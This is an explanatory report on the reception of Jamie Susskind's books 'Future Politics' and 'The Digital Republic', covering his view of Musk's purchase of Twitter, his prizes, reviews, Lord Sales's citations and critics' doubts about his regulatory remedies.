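Elon Musk bid for Twitter in April 2022 and completed the $44 billion purchase on 27 October, according to Project Syndicate's *Killing Twitter*. Susskind discussed the bid in his May essay and in several interviews. Much of the public argument was about whether Musk understood free speech or would run the site well, which Susskind thought missed the point. He told Bristol Ideas that the problem was "the idea of Elon Musk", a private person whose wisdom or foolishness could affect a whole country's public debate, rather than Musk himself.

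A market individualist would see little wrong with the sale of Twitter to Musk. Shareholders wanted the money, and users who disliked the new owner could leave. Competition regulators usually ask whether a purchase will raise prices or weaken competition, and Musk did not own a rival social network. Susskind would also let them consider the diversity of the media and the concentration of political power. He would have a citizens' jury look at the facts of a large technology merger alongside the lawyers and officials.

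If the jury recommended approval, Musk would own Twitter, but under Susskind's scheme he would have professional duties, and the company would have to meet public standards for handling abuse and false information. Inspectors could check whether it did. The same rules would apply to the previous management and to any later owner, so users would know what protection to expect without having to judge Musk himself.

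It is harder to see how this would work across borders. Twitter was an American company with users all over the world, and a British jury might have opposed a sale that an American one approved. Britain could set rules for the service that British users saw, but it would have had much more trouble stopping the sale. Susskind acknowledges that the First Amendment prevents almost any government interference with speech, so some of the standards he wants for social media might not survive in American courts. Under his own democracy principle, he would have little ground to object if Americans prefer it that way.

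## Reviews, prizes, citations and work as a speaker

Most reviewers liked both of Susskind's books on technology. *Future Politics* won an international prize, and a Supreme Court justice drew on it in a lecture. Critics who had doubts usually questioned his remedies.

### The Estoril prize

In May 2019 *Future Politics* won the Global Issues Distinguished Book Prize from the Estoril Conferences, a series of international meetings in Portugal. According to the Refugee Studies Centre at Oxford, which had an author on the shortlist, the prize goes to the book that best deals with significant global issues and offers new ways of thinking about globalisation. The jury, chaired by Politico's global editor Matthew Kaminski, chose from a record 51 submissions.

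The Bookseller reported that Susskind would receive €15,000 and give a keynote speech. His book beat *How Democracies Die* by Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, Branko Milanovic's *Global Inequality*, and two books that the economist Paul Collier wrote or co-wrote. Collier had already shared the prize in 2009. The prize is the most impressive of Susskind's literary honours, because a jury judged his book against the work of well-known academics.

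Littleton Chambers, where Susskind was then practising, dated his Estoril Global Issues Distinguished Book Prize to 2018, the year the book came out. The organisers' notice, *Susskind wins Estoril Global Issues Distinguished Book Prize* (Chandler, 2019), refers to the 2017 conference but cites a news report from May 2019. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Fukuyama awarded international book prize*, the prize is given every other year, with winners listed for 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2015, so the 2018 date must be wrong.

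Stanford also said the prize was for scholarship with "a clear set of policy recommendations". The 2019 description doesn't mention this requirement, which *Future Politics* might not have met.

### Book-of-the-year lists and early reviews

Susskind's profile lists *Future Politics* as a book of the year for the Evening Standard, Prospect and LSE. The Evening Standard columnist Matthew d'Ancona called it the "most interesting exploration yet" of politics in the digital era, according to the publisher's quotations on the bookselling site World of Books.

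Prospect (2018) included *Future Politics* in its round-up of the year's political books, but gave it only one sentence, in brackets, saying that the book tackled at greater length a question from David Runciman's *How Democracy Ends*. It did not otherwise assess the book.

*Ten of the best books of 2019 recommended by LSE blog editors* (Taylor, Taster and colleagues, 2020) includes Susskind's book on the recommendation of one person, Ros Taylor, who edited the university's Brexit blog. Taylor liked that Susskind approached technology as a lawyer rather than a businessman. Taylor also wondered whether tactical-voting websites had already carried out his idea of letting a trusted AI system cast people's votes. The comparison is a bit loose, since those websites only recommend a candidate. According to a note under the list, it gives the editors' views and not the university's.

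Rafael Behr reviewed the book for The Guardian in December 2018. In the passage the publisher quotes, he called it "an impressive feat of intellectual organization" and admired how clearly and briefly Susskind had explained a huge subject. This praise has little bearing on whether Susskind's predictions were right.

Some of the other praise came from people with a connection to Susskind or his ideas. Lawrence Lessig, whose comparison of code to a locked door Susskind borrows, wrote that he believed Susskind was correct. Philip Pettit, whose theory of freedom Susskind later adopted, called the book a "must-read". Intelligence Squared, a company that stages debates and talks, advertised Susskind as acclaimed by Tony Blair, for whom Susskind had worked as a student. Lessig and Pettit are well qualified to judge the subject, but they were unlikely to object to a book that treated their own work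 with such respect.

Jamie Bartlett raised a more philosophical worry in the Catholic Herald, that if technology makes it impossible to do anything bad, people can no longer choose to do good and may not develop moral character. A car that cannot speed would hardly have this effect by itself, because its passengers could still behave badly in many other ways, but the worry becomes more serious as software enforces more of the law. It also applies to good rules that a democracy has chosen, so making the rule-makers accountable would not remove it.

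### What Lord Sales took from *Future Politics*

Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, lectured in London in November 2019 on how the law should respond to algorithms. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (Sales, 2019) cites *Future Politics* in eight footnotes.

Sales began with Susskind's idea of force, using the card game patience as his example. Someone playing with real cards can break the rules, but a computer version will not allow an illegal move. Sales got the example from Susskind's father, Richard, who also commented on a draft of the lecture. In a footnote, Sales gave Jamie's term for the effect. The family connection may explain how Sales came across the book, but he used it too often for the citations to be just a courtesy.

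Sales worried that ordinary software applies the rule its programmers wrote, whereas a judge can interpret a law in the light of fairness when an unusual case comes up. He thought this could "freeze" the existing distribution of power and, citing Susskind on perception-control, warned that people might also stop imagining alternatives. He also cited Susskind's more hopeful suggestion that AI might learn to apply broad standards as well as fixed rules, though in 2019 he thought the technology could not yet do this.

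His longest discussion of the book was about democracy. He quoted Susskind's prediction that the state would gain a "supercharged ability to enforce the law" while some technology companies came to define the limits of people's freedom. He then described the separation of powers that Susskind wanted, under which no company could have a monopoly over force, scrutiny or perception-control, or significant control over more than one of them. Taken literally, this rule would be drastic, since Google's parent company, for example, owns both a search engine and a self-driving car business.

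Sales's main proposal was a public commission of programmers, lawyers and ethicists that could inspect confidential code, publish reports and advise the courts. He cited Susskind only for the point that people were making progress on algorithmic audits. Sales admitted that his commission would mean "an expert elite monitoring an expert elite", a problem that Susskind's citizens' juries would partly avoid.

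Sales also argued that the republican remedy of giving citizens rights would not be enough, because many people would lack the knowledge to use them. Susskind later made a similar point, telling Bristol Ideas in 2022 that a right to sue is not much use when a company damages public debate as a whole, since no individual could easily prove a loss. This was one of his reasons for wanting enforceable standards.

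The American journal Judicature published a version of the lecture as *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021) and kept the reference to Susskind on audits. 11KBW says that two Supreme Court justices, presumably including Sales, have cited his work, but it does not name them. Sales's citations show that a senior judge found the book useful, but they do not show that its ideas have become part of English law, because a lecture does not bind any court.

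### Reviews of *The Digital Republic*

Several major newspapers and magazines reviewed *The Digital Republic* in June and July 2022. John Naughton, in The Observer, liked Susskind's gift for explanation and wrote that the most refreshing thing about the book was its "ideological stance". Susskind had argued for one position in it, after mostly laying out the options in his first book. Charles Arthur reviewed it for The Guardian under a headline about taming big tech. The Economist called it "a wise manifesto for digital democracy" in its headline, although Susskind had avoided promising a blueprint.

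The reviewer for The Irish Times (2022) had expected a book about the big platforms and was pleased to find one about the whole industry. The reviewer highlighted Susskind's argument that technology is subject to plenty of law, contrary to the idea that it is a lawless "wild west", but that much of this law is weak and suits the industry. Large companies can easily afford the paperwork, while small ones without many lawyers struggle, so the rules limit competition. The reviewer's one reservation was that Susskind discussed British and European draft laws that had since changed. This quickly dated some of his examples, but his principles did not depend on the wording of a particular bill.

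In *Rousing the Weary Giants*, published in the Literary Review, Anderson contrasted the book with John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration to governments that they had no sovereignty on the internet. Anderson noted that Susskind understands the appeal of market individualism even though he condemns it.

Adam Cohen, in The New York Times, praised Susskind for offering solutions as well as describing the problem. He found the book too idealistic, but wrote that "an excess of idealism is not the worst thing" in someone trying to put the world right. He recommended the book as a valuable guide.

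Susskind does not seem to have answered Cohen directly, but he made a relevant remark to Bristol Ideas that September, when Andrew Kelly asked him how slow institutions could keep up with fast technology. Susskind said that they would never do so perfectly, and that the test was "can we do something better than what we currently have?" He makes much the same argument in the book, saying that the difficulty of governing well is a reason to do better, not to do nothing.

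This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a reform because it would have flaws, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that the reform will happen at all, and a charge of idealism may mean either. Susskind was frank about the obstacles, saying that technology companies often outmatch regulators in court and attract the scientists whom public bodies need, and that citizens' juries may require more of people than many think they can manage.

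The Online Safety Act has since given social networks duties quite close to the ones he wanted, so that part of his programme was clearly not too idealistic for a parliament to accept. But nothing similar has happened with his idea of citizens' juries for technology mergers, which would require officials to share a power they now hold alone.

### Are the remedies too thin or too familiar?

Varghese's 2026 review of *Future Politics* is mostly admiring, and he argues that later events have confirmed Susskind's foresight. His best-known example, the Cambridge Analytica scandal, does not really support this, because the story broke in March 2018, some months before the book appeared. His criticism of Susskind's remedies is stronger. He calls transparency and the separation of powers "powerful slogans" that lack detail, and asks how anyone could make an algorithm transparent if it is too complex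 for people to understand. He also doubts that national institutions could control companies that operate beyond any one country's reach.

He does not discuss *The Digital Republic*, which answers his question about complexity fairly well. With the inspections and shifted burden of proof it proposes, a regulator could hold a company responsible for a system's results even if nobody fully understood the software.

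But inspections can only find what the law forbids. Susskind told Democracy Paradox in 2023 that people with Hotmail addresses were apparently twice as likely to crash their cars. An insurer that charged them more could pass a test for racial or sexual discrimination, but legislators would still have to decide whether its prices were fair. His interviewer pointed out that Americans also disagree about when unequal results amount to unlawful discrimination. An inspector's figures might therefore be clear without settling the argument.

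The second book is less convincing on national power. Susskind points out that social networks already follow different rules in different places, as when Twitter hid swastikas from users in Germany. He accepts that companies may move to countries with looser rules, but expects the European Union and the United States to set standards that others will follow. He also wants competition regulators to have a wider remit, which would at least let them enforce his separation of powers, though they would still need to know how much power is too much.

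His own work for the Information Commissioner shows how hard enforcement can be. The Commissioner fined Clearview AI in May 2022, a few weeks before *The Digital Republic* was published in Britain. Clearview lost in the Upper Tribunal in October 2025 but continued to contest whether British law applied. Varghese's doubt about national institutions therefore still holds, at least for companies that don't need to keep a business in the country.

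In a review of *The Digital Republic* for Development Education Review, Su-ming Khoo, a sociologist at the University of Galway, found the later remedies "quite familiar". That is a fair description, since Susskind borrows many of them from medicine, finance and food safety. He would probably not object, because he argues that technology should no longer be exempt from rules that other industries accept. Familiar remedies are also useful because people know roughly how they work.

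Khoo's deeper objection is to republicanism itself. Elites have often used it to justify their own rule, and Khoo argues that the modern version appeals to theorists who have imagined oppression but not experienced it. Susskind might have replied with the causes he listed on Democracy Paradox, which included ending slavery and giving workers rights. Those examples show that republican ideas can help oppressed people, but not that oppressed people have been the ones using them.

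Khoo also calls Susskind "oddly ambivalent" about the state. The ambivalence is deliberate, since his parsimony principle is meant to limit the state. But he says little about Khoo's preferred alternative, in which citizens and public bodies build their own shared technology. Campaign groups were already doing this when they formed the Association for Progressive Communications in 1990. Better rules for Facebook would still leave people dependent on it, and a republican ought to be interested in ways to avoid that.

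### Lectures, journalism and recent work

In a Sydney talk called *Democracy in the digital age*, Susskind urged people to look at technology as citizens and not just as consumers. He gave the keynote for SCL, the technology lawyers' society, in September 2020, and discussed *The Digital Republic* at Intelligence Squared in June 2022. According to 11KBW, he was also asked to deliver the 2022 Leverhulme Lecture, which he called "The End of Public and Private". The title fits two themes of his books: private companies with political power, and devices that record people's private lives.

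His journalism includes a 2018 New York Times article on chatbots and a 2022 column for TIME, "We Can Regulate Social Media without Censorship. Here's How". In interviews he argued for leaving individual posts alone on the practical ground that there are far too many for a government to examine.

He is similarly cautious about anonymity. It protects whistleblowers and people resisting governments but also makes some users behave much worse. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that he would not want one rule for every site. A service for children might reasonably ban anonymous accounts, and Twitter might need tighter rules because its design made mass harassment easy.

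11KBW's list of Susskind's "recent" work names five publications, four of which were already in the biography that SCL published in 2020. That biography also included several of the universities and companies where he is said to have spoken recently. He has also written for lawyers, co-authoring two chapters in *International Employment Disputes* (2019).

Susskind has not published another book since *The Digital Republic*. He was still giving interviews about it in 2023, but his most prominent work since then has been in court and for regulators. His chambers says he accepts only a limited number of cases each year.
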